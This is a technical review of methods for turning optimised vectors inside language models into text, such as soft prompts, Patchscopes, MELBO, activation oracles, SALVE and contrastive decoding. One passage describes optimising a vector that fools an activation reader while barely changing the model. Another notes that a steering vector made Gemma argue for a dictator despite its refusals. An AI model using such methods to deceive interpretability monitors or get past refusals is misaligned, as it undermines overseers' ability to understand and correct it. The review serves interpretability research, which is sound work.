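# Contrastive decoding for turning optimised vectors inside language models into plain-text explanations

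## What it means to put a vector into words

A language model computes with lists of numbers called vectors. Researchers can search for a vector that makes a model behave in a particular way, but they often find one without learning what it means. One way to interpret the vector is to insert it into the model as it runs and ask the model for a description. Contrastive decoding corrects this description for what the model would have written anyway by subtracting, at each word, the scores the model gives without the vector from the scores it gives with it. It is still disputed whether the resulting text describes the vector or reflects the tendencies of the system that wrote it.

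Putting vectors into words could help reveal traits hidden in training data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told one copy of a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second copy trained on those numbers can pick up the preference, even though the numbers contain no visible reference to cats. Harmful traits could enter a model's training data the same way. The researchers searched for vectors that made an unmodified model continue the sequences as the first copy had, then asked the model to put those vectors into words. After some further searching among candidate sentences, they found an instruction for an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

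### The parts of a language model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the model's fixed vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In a toy model with three numbers per token, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) and "dog" might be (0.8, 0.2, 0.3). These vectors are close together because the two words appear in similar sentences. Real models use thousands of numbers per token.

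The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model with eight billion parameters. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. In the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", the activation at the final word mostly represents Wales in the first layers, but a few layers later it represents Diana.

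From the last layer's activation the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for that token coming next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

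### Recorded vectors and optimised vectors

The ordinary way to get a vector with a known meaning is to record it while the model reads. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) sets out the common recipes for steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the simplest recipe a researcher runs two prompts that differ in one respect, records the activation at the same layer for each, and subtracts one from the other. Contrastive Activation Addition does this for many pairs of prompts and averages the differences. (The contrast there is between two texts. Contrastive decoding compares two runs of the model while it writes its answer.)

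A recorded vector comes from known texts, so if a description of it mentions xylophones, one can check whether those texts were about xylophones. This checks where the vector came from, not what it does. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which studies one of the newer kinds of model trained to describe activations, built steering vectors for a list of 58 concepts, using 64 pairs of passages for each. It had to drop xylophones from the list because the vector did not make the model talk about them.

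An optimised vector comes from gradient descent rather than from a source text. Gradient descent starts from a list of numbers, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts every number to bring the model's behaviour closer to a stated goal. A sequence of optimised vectors used in place of word embeddings is called a soft prompt. Hu and colleagues started theirs from 128 vectors of noise, placed where the embeddings of the model's standing instructions would normally go. In general, no sentence would produce the vectors that result. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) point out in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* that nothing in the training of a soft prompt ties it to natural language.

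A description of an optimised vector can still be checked against the goal of the optimisation, but the goal may not cover everything the vector encodes. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The dataset is notorious for shortcuts, because certain words, including negations, tend to appear with certain answers. Descriptions drawn from these soft prompts contained such words more often as training went on, and where they appeared, the model's answers leaned towards the matching class. Someone who knew only the goal would have said that the vectors encoded "judge whether this follows" and missed the shortcuts.

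### Reading a vector as a list of tokens

The crudest way to put a vector into words is to list the tokens whose embeddings are closest to it. In the toy model above, (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) becomes "cat". *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester et al., 2021) tested this on soft prompts. The five nearest neighbours of a trained vector formed tight clusters of related words, unlike those of random vectors, and the task's class names often appeared among the trained vectors' neighbours. Both findings suggest that the neighbours carry some information. But in prompts of about a hundred vectors, several vectors often shared the same neighbours, and the sequence of nearest tokens did not read as an instruction.

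*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) soon revealed a worse difficulty. A soft prompt can solve a task and yet round to an arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task, while staying within 2 per cent of the best accuracy for a soft prompt of that size. Such prompts were easier to find in larger models. This is probably because a space of thousands of dimensions leaves a large region around each token, and an optimiser can find a working vector in almost any part of the space. A soft prompt that rounds to "sort these reviews by sentiment" may therefore do that or something else entirely.

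*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) distinguishes a string that a person can read from a string that reflects the soft prompt. The second property is faithfulness: an explanation is faithful if it reports what the vector carries, whether or not it sounds plausible. Forcing the optimiser to use only real token embeddings secures faithfulness, because rounding then loses nothing, but the resulting string may still be gibberish. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that methods that push for readable prompts often do worse at the task.

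Projection onto the vocabulary is a better readout, because it asks which words the vector promotes instead of which words it resembles. It treats the vector as if it had come out of the model's last layer and computes logits from it directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write it as

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

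where v is the vector, LayerNorm is the model's standard rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into logits, and w holds one score per token. The highest scores belong to the tokens that the vector promotes and the lowest to those it suppresses. The whole thing costs one matrix multiplication.

To turn the scores into an explanation, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the top and bottom 50 tokens to another language model, GPT-4o mini, and had it write a description. They tested the descriptions by showing a judge model three sets of texts, only one of which came from a model with the described vector turned up. For one group of vectors in Google's Gemma 2, the judge picked the right set 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for descriptions based on the texts that most strongly activate a vector and 33 per cent for guessing. That is a respectable result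 for a method that needs so little compute, though the judge was still often wrong.

Part of the problem is that projection produces a list of words with no grammar to show how they are related. "Prince", "wife" and "Wales" could refer to a marriage, a title or a tourist brochure. Someone has to guess the connection, and if a second language model does this, its guess goes into the explanation along with the evidence. Projection also works poorly on vectors from early layers, which the model has not yet converted into the form its output step uses.

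### Putting the vector into a running model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let the model do the translating. Researchers had been moving activations from one run of a model into another for some years, mostly to find out where a model keeps a given fact. The new idea was to choose the second run so that it would produce a description. In the version for names and other entities, it goes like this:

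1. Run the model on a source prompt, say "Diana, Princess of Wales", and record the activation at a chosen position and layer. For Diana the position is the last token.
2. Start a separate run on a target prompt that invites a description. Theirs began "Syria: Country in the Middle East", went on to describe Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in the same style, and ended with a bare "x" as a placeholder.
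3. When this second run reaches the chosen layer, replace the activation at "x" with the recorded one.
4. Let the run continue from there and generate text.

Step 3 is the injection, and the text from step 4 is a verbalisation. The injection makes the replacement h̄(ℓ*, i*) ← f(h(ℓ, i)), where h is the activation in the source run at layer ℓ and position i, and h̄ is the activation in the target run at layer ℓ* and position i*. The function f can translate activations between two models. Within a single model, it usually leaves the activation unchanged.

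With Diana's name as the source, the model Vicuna 13B produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from the activations of the first two layers. From layer 4 it produced the title of a queen or queen consort, and from layer 6 it identified Diana, giving her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. A list of tokens would not show the meaning of a phrase building up across layers like this. The run that generated these descriptions did not have access to the source prompt, so anything specific to Diana had to come from a single vector.

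Step 1 is unnecessary for an optimised vector, which goes straight into the slot. Ramati and colleagues kept a version of step 1 for their soft prompts. They ran the soft prompt through the model and put the resulting activations into a row of x's that followed a few worked examples of task descriptions.

### The describing model's own habits

The output of the second run depends on the injected vector, the target prompt and what the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the injection can add information, so a verbalisation shows what the model can infer from a vector, which may be more than the vector contains.

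Sometimes the description comes from the target prompt instead of the injected vector. When the source was "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's description went from a type of pasta to a hotel chain to the socialite over the first six layers. From layer 7 on, it fluently and correctly described the x in the target prompt instead, first as "Placeholder for a variable or concept" and by layer 10 as "x is a placeholder". The vector was injected at a late layer, after the early layers had processed the letter x, and the words generated afterwards could still draw on that processing.

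Kongsomjit and colleagues found a subtler case when they tried Ramati's method on a large set of new soft prompts. One of these prompts sorted sentences by musical instrument (drum, piano, violin, flute or guitar). The method verbalised it as "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which has the form of the worked examples in the target prompt but says nothing about the vector's task. The method recovered none of the class names in the new set, although it had often done well on Ramati's own tasks. Part of the explanation is the choice of layers. A 32-layer model has 1,024 pairs of source and target layers, and most of them produce nonsense. Finding a good pair requires scoring the results against known task descriptions, which an unknown vector does not have.

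Ramati and colleagues found that descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompts became better at their tasks. A fixed habit would not improve along with the vector, so habit alone doesn't explain the earlier successes. But a single correct description of a sentiment task is weak evidence, because "positive or negative" is a fair guess about any classification task, and the model might well have written the same description for a vector of noise.

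The answer can also come from the describing model's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a common test in which a model receives activations from a text about a country, such as the United States, and has to name its currency. They gave the same questions to a model that had the text but no activations. On Llama 3.1, this text-only model averaged 64 per cent, compared with 38 for Patchscopes and 64 for a model trained to answer questions about activations. All of these models can already name the dollar as the US currency, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of what the activation contained.

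In their clearest experiment, Li and colleagues taught only the describing model about made-up people and their favourite foods and games, then had it describe activations from a model that had not been taught these facts. A faithful description would have scored zero. Patchscopes scored between 24 and 50 per cent, depending on the attribute, and the specially trained model between 12 and 45. Lucky guesses inflate these figures, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got one attempt per layer. But a describing model without the extra teaching had scored zero on similar made-up facts, so the answers can only have come from the describing model.

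Li and colleagues used only recorded vectors in that study, so they could compare each verbalisation with the text behind it. An optimised vector has no source text to compare against. When Hu and colleagues asked their model to repeat a soft prompt as words, it often produced "You are a helpful assistant". The optimiser may have found something equivalent to that bland instruction, or the vector may have had no effect and the model wrote what it usually writes. Both would give the same output, so telling them apart requires knowing how likely the model was to write those words without the vector, which is the quantity that contrastive decoding subtracts.

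## Obtaining the vector by optimisation

To find a vector by gradient descent, a researcher freezes the model's weights, chooses a layer and one or more token positions where the vector will enter, and writes down a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches the goal. The search is for

v* = argmin L(v)

and it repeats one step many times:

v ← v − η ∇L(v)

The gradient ∇L(v) gives, for each number in v, how fast the loss would rise if that number grew, and η is a small step size. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model from Alibaba, v has 2,048 entries, and the model's 1.8 billion weights stay fixed. Optimisation changes v only to reduce the loss, so what a description of v can recover depends on which loss the researcher picked.

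### Fitting a set of responses

The most familiar loss measures how badly the model predicts a set of wanted responses. For prompts x and responses y, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L(v) = − Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; v)

where p is the probability the model gives with v in place. A response token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11.

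Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained vectors for Google's Gemma 3 12B on data that implied a fact without stating it, then tested whether the model could use the fact. In one task, the data gave distances and compass directions between real cities and a coded one, such as "City 12345", and the model had to identify the coded city. In another, the model learned to predict the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned to consistently pick the riskier or the safer of two unlabelled options, and the researchers then asked about its attitude to risk. In the last, its risky choices depended on a trigger in the prompt, and they asked whether it had such a trigger.

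The researchers began with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small matrices alongside the model's own weights. On the city, function and risk tasks, they looked at what one trained layer added to the activations at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage. The additions lay along nearly the same line at every position, so the fine-tuning had more or less learned one vector. They then trained a vector directly, starting from random numbers, and it worked as well as LoRA or better on those three tasks. On the trigger task, the model with the vector got almost every unseen example of the training exercise right, but it answered questions about the trigger worse than it had without the vector. LoRA also failed on that task, so using a single vector may not be the cause.

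In the city task, a vector trained only on distances and directions sometimes let the model name the city, which is encouraging for attempts to put such vectors into words. Projecting vectors onto the vocabulary gave less consistent results. When Wang and colleagues projected a "safe choice" vector extracted from LoRA, the top ten tokens included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave "teger", "URI" and "engender".

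### Producing a large change in later layers

Someone looking for behaviour that nobody has anticipated cannot write down the responses in advance. A method from 2024 called MELBO, short for mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours, rewards any large effect instead. It adds v at an early layer and looks for

max over ‖v‖ = R of Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢ,ₜ(v) − Zᵢ,ₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q)

Here Zᵢ,ₜ(v) is the activation at a later layer for prompt i and token position t when v is present, and Zᵢ,ₜ(0) is the same activation without v. R fixes the length of v. Setting p to 2 treats all positions alike, and a higher p favours vectors that cause large changes at a few positions. The exponent q only adjusts the shape of the objective.

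*Deep Causal Transcoding*, the follow-up to the original method, argues that a direction whose effects persist is probably one the model uses, and not gibberish, because deep networks damp most random disturbances within a few layers. The results give this some support. On the base version of Qwen-1.8B, 7 of 32 vectors trained on a single arithmetic prompt made the model work through the sum in steps. One of them raised its accuracy on other sums from 11 to 63 per cent. A vector for a larger Qwen model made it answer everything as if the question were about the video game Minecraft. Asked how to tame a cat, it recommended raw fish. The vector also did some damage, because the model recommended fish for taming wolves too, which is wrong in the game, although it gave the right answer without the vector.

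The follow-up's method can train 512 vectors for a seven-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one H100 chip. Working out what each vector does by reading steered text takes far longer, so MELBO vectors are obvious candidates for automatic description. Their descriptions are also the hardest to check, because the vectors were trained only to cause a large change, and any description is compatible with that goal.

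### Convincing a model that reads activations

One can also start with a description and fit a vector to it. Anthropic fine-tuned language models, called Activation Oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations are added at layer 1 of the oracle, at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The training questions covered the instructions behind a conversation, yes-or-no properties of texts, and the words before or after an activation's position. Anthropic cautions that the oracles' answers, too, may include guesses.

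In an informal experiment with Gemma 2 9B, the experimenter ran such a reader backwards, searching for a vector that would make it answer a question with a chosen word. The loss was

L(v) = max(0, −log p(word | question, v) − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

where p is the reader's probability. The first term reaches zero once the reader gives the word a probability of 99 per cent, and the second keeps the length of v near 1. The experimenter then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it to the original model at layer 21.

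Some of these vectors also steered the original model. When asked for five animals, Gemma normally listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the "bird" vector it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. A "fascism" vector made it set out arguments for a dictator, which it otherwise refused to do. The vector for "the user is a man" changed its suggestions for wedding clothes from a dress and veil to a shirt, jacket and trousers, but only when subtracted. "Sycophantic" worked in perhaps 30 per cent of attempts, "communist" hardly worked at all, and vectors for owls and for business writing had no visible effect. The experimenter roughly estimated that most examples showed a signal about 40 per cent of the time.

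The experimenter next looked for a vector that the reader would confidently identify as the target concept but that would have little effect on the model. The loss now included a penalty equal to the mean squared change in the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. This worked for birds. The change fell from 52 to 1.5, the reader's confidence stayed above 99 per cent, and the steered model went back to naming dogs, cats, elephants, giraffes and lions. Multiplying the vector by 1,000 made the text incoherent, but it still did not mention birds. The result held in three attempts, though no other concept gave such a clear result.

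A single vector found by searching for a failure can't show how often readers misread ordinary activations, but it does show that a confident reading doesn't prove an effect on the original model. The set-up is also ambiguous because the reader is itself a fine-tuned copy of Gemma. A vector entering at its first layer might simply push it towards writing "bird", as a steering vector would. The experimenter doubted this because the two layers represent concepts very differently, but had no reader built from another model to test it.

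### Many vectors for one job

Wang and colleagues compared their trained vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(v, w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The trained vectors for coded cities and functions had very low cosine similarity with the vectors one would expect, which are differences in activations. For London, the difference vector is the model's activation on "London", averaged over many uses, minus its activation on "City 12345". In early layers, these difference vectors also worked well on the tests. A function's trained vector was no closer to its own difference vector than to those of other functions. Retraining on one function with five random seeds also gave vectors with low similarity to each other.

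Recorded vectors vary less than optimised ones when the procedure is repeated, because an average converges as data accumulate, whereas gradient descent stops at the first solution it reaches. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built difference vectors from random samples of paired texts on 36 datasets. Most vectors built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500.

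A small example shows how there can be so many solutions. Suppose a task depends only on the gap between two logits, and a vector with three entries changes that gap by 2v₁ + v₂. Then (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all raise it by 2. The first two are at right angles, and the 5 in the last has no effect on the task whatever. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general form. For small vectors the logits are approximately

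o(v) ≈ o(0) + αJv

where α is the steering strength (a different quantity from the contrast strength in contrastive decoding) and J, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular vectors to recorded steering vectors in two models and found negligible differences in traits such as politeness, but most random directions do little to a model anyway. They also compared two methods of recording a vector. In one case, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had nearly the same measured effect, which could mean either that they were equivalent or that neither did much.

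Better evidence comes from a search that used MELBO's vectors. It started from a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code, then trained new vectors to reproduce the same layer-16 activations while staying perpendicular to every earlier vector. According to *Deep Causal Transcoding*, this produced more than 800 code-writing vectors. Few of them could contain much of a single "code" direction, because at most 1/c² mutually perpendicular vectors can have a cosine of c or more with any one direction. For a cosine of 0.3, the limit is 11 vectors. Among 800, the average squared cosine cannot exceed 1/800, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.035.

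*Deep Causal Transcoding* suggests that a model may hold many directions for what a person would call one concept. The optimiser may instead have found tricks the model never uses on ordinary text. The new vectors had lengths of around 20, compared with 7 for the original, and stopped working when shortened to 7, which supports the second explanation. However, they kept working on prompts they were not trained on, which counts against it. Neither explanation seems to account for all the results.

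Either account has the same consequence for descriptions. Suppose five training runs produce five different vectors for Tokyo, and the model describes each one as "Tokyo". The description fits the function they share but omits whatever is peculiar to each, and the agreement between the five descriptions cannot reveal what is missing. In the Gemma experiment, one vector optimised for "the user is a man" also made the model reply in Dutch. "The user is a man" would have described the objective well, but it would have been a poor description of the vector because it omits the switch to Dutch.

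### Choices that affect the description later

The layer matters because a model represents the same thing differently at different depths. Wang and colleagues' single-layer adapters worked best at layer 22 for risk, layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2. Anthropic's readers take activations from several layers through one entry point, but their prompts include the layer each activation came from, and they were trained to use that information. An ordinary model asked to describe a vector has neither the information nor the training. Differences between layers also make cosine similarities harder to interpret. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a recorded vector that aligned with none of its counterparts from other datasets but still changed behaviour on one of those datasets. The vector came from layer 3, so part of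 the mismatch may be due to depth.

The token position used to optimise a vector affects how naturally the vector fits into a prompt that asks for a description. For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, which stand for a thing, much like the placeholder in a description prompt. For risk, they added it at the last token before the answer, where it only had to shift the model's choice. Such a vector may not be in a form that the model can process as the subject of a sentence.

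The length of the vector can decide whether there is anything to describe. MELBO vectors do nothing when too short and produce nonsense when too long. *Deep Causal Transcoding* sets the length by trying random directions and measuring how far the true change in later layers departs from a straight-line prediction:

E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(Rv) − RJv‖²

Here Δ(Rv) is the change that a vector of length R causes in the later layer, and J contains that layer's rates of response. The method picks the R at which E reaches a preset level, on the theory that a model's useful computation starts where its response stops being proportional. Many description methods rescale a vector before injecting it. If the vector's effect depends on its length, as it did for the 800 code vectors, rescaling may remove the effect to be explained.

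Researchers also choose how many vectors to train together. Neologism learning trains one embedding for a made-up word, while Hu and colleagues' soft prompt had 128 vectors. The content of a long soft prompt may depend on how its vectors interact, so describing them one at a time could miss it. Optimisation also has many possible solutions, and the one it reaches depends on the starting point. MELBO uses this to collect different behaviours, but someone who wants to know what a model learns from a dataset has to treat this variation as noise.

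An optimised vector may also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that this is almost certain for steering with random vectors or differences of averages. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The distance between a steered activation and any such point is a smooth function of the model's weights that is zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Even if a vector is built to force a match at one token, the match fails at the next.

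The proof concerns exact matches, so it would apply even to a displacement too small to notice. It also leaves open whether text can produce the same behaviour without an exact match. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searched for a string of ordinary tokens that, when added to a prompt, minimised the squared distance between the resulting activations and those under a steering vector for answering in German. The best strings reproduced the German answers almost perfectly.

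Moving activations far from their normal range can still cause errors. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved activations from one day of the week towards another. When the path followed the curve of normal activations, the model's predictions went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When the path was a straight line, as it is when a vector is added, the predictions jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. A model describing an optimised vector may similarly be working from activations that never occurred in training. Subtracting a pass without the vector would not remove the resulting errors, because they occur only when the vector is present.

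## Asking the model to describe the vector, without a contrast

The simplest way to read an optimised vector is to leave it where it was trained and ask the model to describe it. Hu and colleagues recovered the instruction about cats this way. Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), first puts a 128-vector soft prompt in place of the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and trains it on the number sequences for 2,500 steps. The researchers then keep the trained vectors there and send the model a message such as "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." They also start the answer themselves, here with an opening quotation mark, so that the model goes straight to the text.

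Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model can sometimes describe a vector even though the optimiser scored the vectors only on numbers. Optimisation may find an input that means something to the model, which the model can then put into words. Or a model that picks up a behaviour through a soft prompt may become able to state it, as sometimes happens in ordinary fine-tuning. They add that the ability is not well understood. Even the smallest model they tried, with one billion parameters, could describe vectors this way.

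### Generic and repeated text

The request often fails. The model may answer with the generic "You are a helpful assistant" or repeat the user's message. One would expect both answers from a model that gets little information from the vectors, because many system prompts begin with those words and the user's message is the only readable text the model can copy.

Generic text can be hard to recognise because it differs between models. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained soft prompts on randomly chosen preference data, which pairs better responses with worse ones. One of the texts from Qwen2.5 began "You are a helpful assistant in a chat interface". In two of its three runs, OLMo 3 produced "You are DeepSeek R1", which names an unrelated model. Someone who saw only the OLMo 3 text could mistake it for a discovery about the vectors.

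A model asked to describe an optimised vector can also describe the vector's starting point. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for detecting objects in pictures, starting from the embedding of a space character. When the researchers asked the model to describe the trained vectors, it named the closest text token, which was usually still the space. Adding a picture to the request didn't help, because the vectors then made the model list detections instead of describing them.

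The researchers got further by instead having the model describe the objects in the pictures with the soft prompt active, then condensing the descriptions into an ordinary prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added only 0.3 points on average, though it added 4.1 on aerial images. Without that comparison, the score of 12.5 would have looked like a successful reading of the soft prompt.

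### Choosing sentences by their loss

SALVE deals with unreliable answers by generating many sentences and testing them, in a procedure called beam search:

1. Start with four empty texts.
2. With the soft prompt in place, have the model write 16 possible next sentences for each text.
3. Take the soft prompt out, put each candidate text in its place as ordinary words, and measure the loss on 256 training examples.
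4. Keep the four texts with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 12 rounds in all.

The result is the text with the lowest loss at any stage, so it can be shorter than 12 sentences. A full run scores up to 4 × 16 × 12 = 768 texts. Unfinished texts are worth testing because the loss of the opening sentences generally predicts the loss of the full text.

A short proof explains why the loss is a sensible guide. If s* is the prompt that produced the data and s is a candidate, the expected loss is

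L(s) = E[ H(p(· | x, s*)) ] + E[ D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s)) ]

where E averages over the queries x. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the responses are even to a model that has the true prompt, and it is the same for every candidate. The divergence D measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. On average, therefore, no prompt can beat the true one. The real data depart from these conditions a little, because the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens and the researchers discarded badly formatted responses.

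The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls), with five runs for each. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. When the researchers used its texts as system prompts, the model gave that animal as its favourite 88 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for an empty prompt. The average loss was 0.437, against 0.523 for an empty prompt and 0.410 for the true one. SALVE therefore closed

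(0.523 − 0.437) / (0.523 − 0.410) = 0.086 / 0.113 ≈ 76 per cent

of the gap.

Hu and colleagues compared this with methods that search directly for a string of tokens. The best known, GCG, uses gradients to guess which single-token swaps would lower the loss, tries 512 of them at each step and keeps the best. GBDA optimises a probability distribution over the tokens at each position. Hu and colleagues also tested LARGO, which SALVE builds on. LARGO asks the model for one description of the soft prompt, uses it as the starting point for more optimisation, and repeats the cycle.

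| Text used as the system prompt | Loss | Share of gap closed | Runs naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | 100% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE, best of many complete texts | 0.441 | 73% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 47% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG with a penalty for unnatural text | 0.517 | 5% | 0 of 20 |
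| Empty prompt | 0.523 | 0% | – |

GCG produced gibberish that closed nearly half the gap. Its best text for the cat data begins "-as fungal NK Willow school". Penalising unnatural text made the strings more readable but lost almost all of the improvement.

LARGO and GBDA had nearly the same loss, but only LARGO named the animal, so a low loss doesn't make a text informative. GBDA's best string for the cat data is mostly nonsense, but it contains "Animals likes" and "loving", which hint at the right theme. A model that writes its own description can turn such a hint into a sentence, but it does so with the same tendencies that produce "You are a helpful assistant", and it may get the details wrong. For example, LARGO's best text for the owl data is a fluent declaration of love for "Bumblebee like birds".

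Beam search wasn't essential here. Sampling a similar number of complete texts and keeping the one with the lowest loss also named the animal in 18 runs. The soft prompt seems to have mattered more. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed 400 prompts per run for scoring on the same data, none of the selected prompts named the animal, and their average loss was worse than that of an empty prompt. This control is imperfect because GPT-5.4-mini is a different model and could see the number sequences, so it often wrote instructions for solving number puzzles.

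### Where the search falls short

Beam search made more difference on harder data. In one experiment, a steering vector, instead of a prompt, gave the model that generated the numbers its preference for an animal. Over 108 runs with nine animals and three models, SALVE named the animal 22 times, compared with nine times for picking the best complete text. In another 36 runs, the search considered a text that named the animal but chose a different text. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more generic prompt sometimes fits the numbers better, because a prompt can't express every effect of the steering on them.

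These counts rely on word matching, which is a loose test. One success for "dog" is a questionnaire about whether dogs should be neutered, and another is a request for a sentence using "dog, cat, owner, park, play". A typical run has several hundred candidates, so some will mention a common animal by chance. In a separate experiment on data selected to make models flatter their users, a text from Qwen contained the words "5% of your responses will include cat pictures". It is therefore unclear how many of the 36 rejected texts were correct readings. This is less of a problem for the main test, where the texts changed which animal the model named as its favourite.

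The search can also keep irrelevant material. From the flattery data, OLMo 3 produced a text that promised only compliments but also included a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs". Because the search scores the text so far as a whole, a useless sentence can remain alongside useful ones. Habits from the model's training can also appear in the text. In another experiment, the researchers trained soft prompts on harmful answers written in a cipher. The texts recovered from Gemma 4 were often statements about refusing harmful requests, nearly the opposite of what the data demonstrated. Hu and colleagues suspect that Gemma's safety training influenced how it described the vectors.

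### Selecting sentences or changing words

Search by loss lets the model write sentences as usual, then discards those that do badly on the data. Contrastive decoding acts during the writing, lowering the score of each word the model would have written without the vector, so generic sentences are less likely to appear.

The difference matters most when the model rarely produces the right description. Suppose a soft prompt leads the model to mention cats in 5 per cent of opening sentences. SALVE draws 64 opening sentences in its first round, so the chance that at least one mentions cats is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 per cent. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance falls to 6 per cent, and the search will probably have only generic sentences to choose from. A contrast could raise that rate by changing the probabilities from which the sentences are drawn. But it could just as easily raise the rate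 of an irrelevant word, and contrastive decoding would not test whether the finished sentence has the effect it describes.

The search also needs data to score against. SALVE uses the number sequences, but someone who receives a vector without its training data can't compute a loss. Contrastive decoding needs only the model and the vector, so it also applies to MELBO vectors, which have no set of correct responses.

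Even when data are available, a good score is evidence about the data and not directly about the vector. Step 3 removes the soft prompt before the test, so a sentence that came from the model's default tendencies rather than the vector scores just as well if it fits the data. This suits Hu and colleagues, who wanted to know what a dataset teaches. But it could mislead someone who wants to know what a particular vector contains, because the search may rank a true statement about the data above an accurate description of a flawed vector.

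Kongsomjit and colleagues train a separate model to translate soft prompts into text, instead of asking the original model to describe them. When they used the translations as prompts, these kept on average only 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance, though this was better than the methods they compared it with.

### Making the vector larger

Sometimes a description fails because the vector has too little influence on the run. In *Superscopes*, Jacobi and Niv (2025) multiplied vectors by a constant before injecting them with the Patchscopes procedure. Many of their vectors came from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately and adds its result to the activation. For the end of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", a multiplier of 3 produced "Chemical Compound", 9 produced "Rock band" and 12 produced "Band from California". All three answers are fluent, so someone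 who didn't know the source would have little reason to trust the last one most. The comparison with ordinary Patchscopes is also uneven, because Superscopes could choose from at least six multipliers while Patchscopes had only one.

Amplifying the vector too much brings back the generic text. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, researchers studied directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate components. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", injected a direction at the "X", and tried 32 sizes between 0 and 200. Small vectors led to contradictory definitions, while large ones led to empty definitions such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". A reader who tried the method noticed that large vectors also pushed the answers towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because of the placeholder.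 Shortening the request and replacing "X" with the token for unknown text made the descriptions more consistent.

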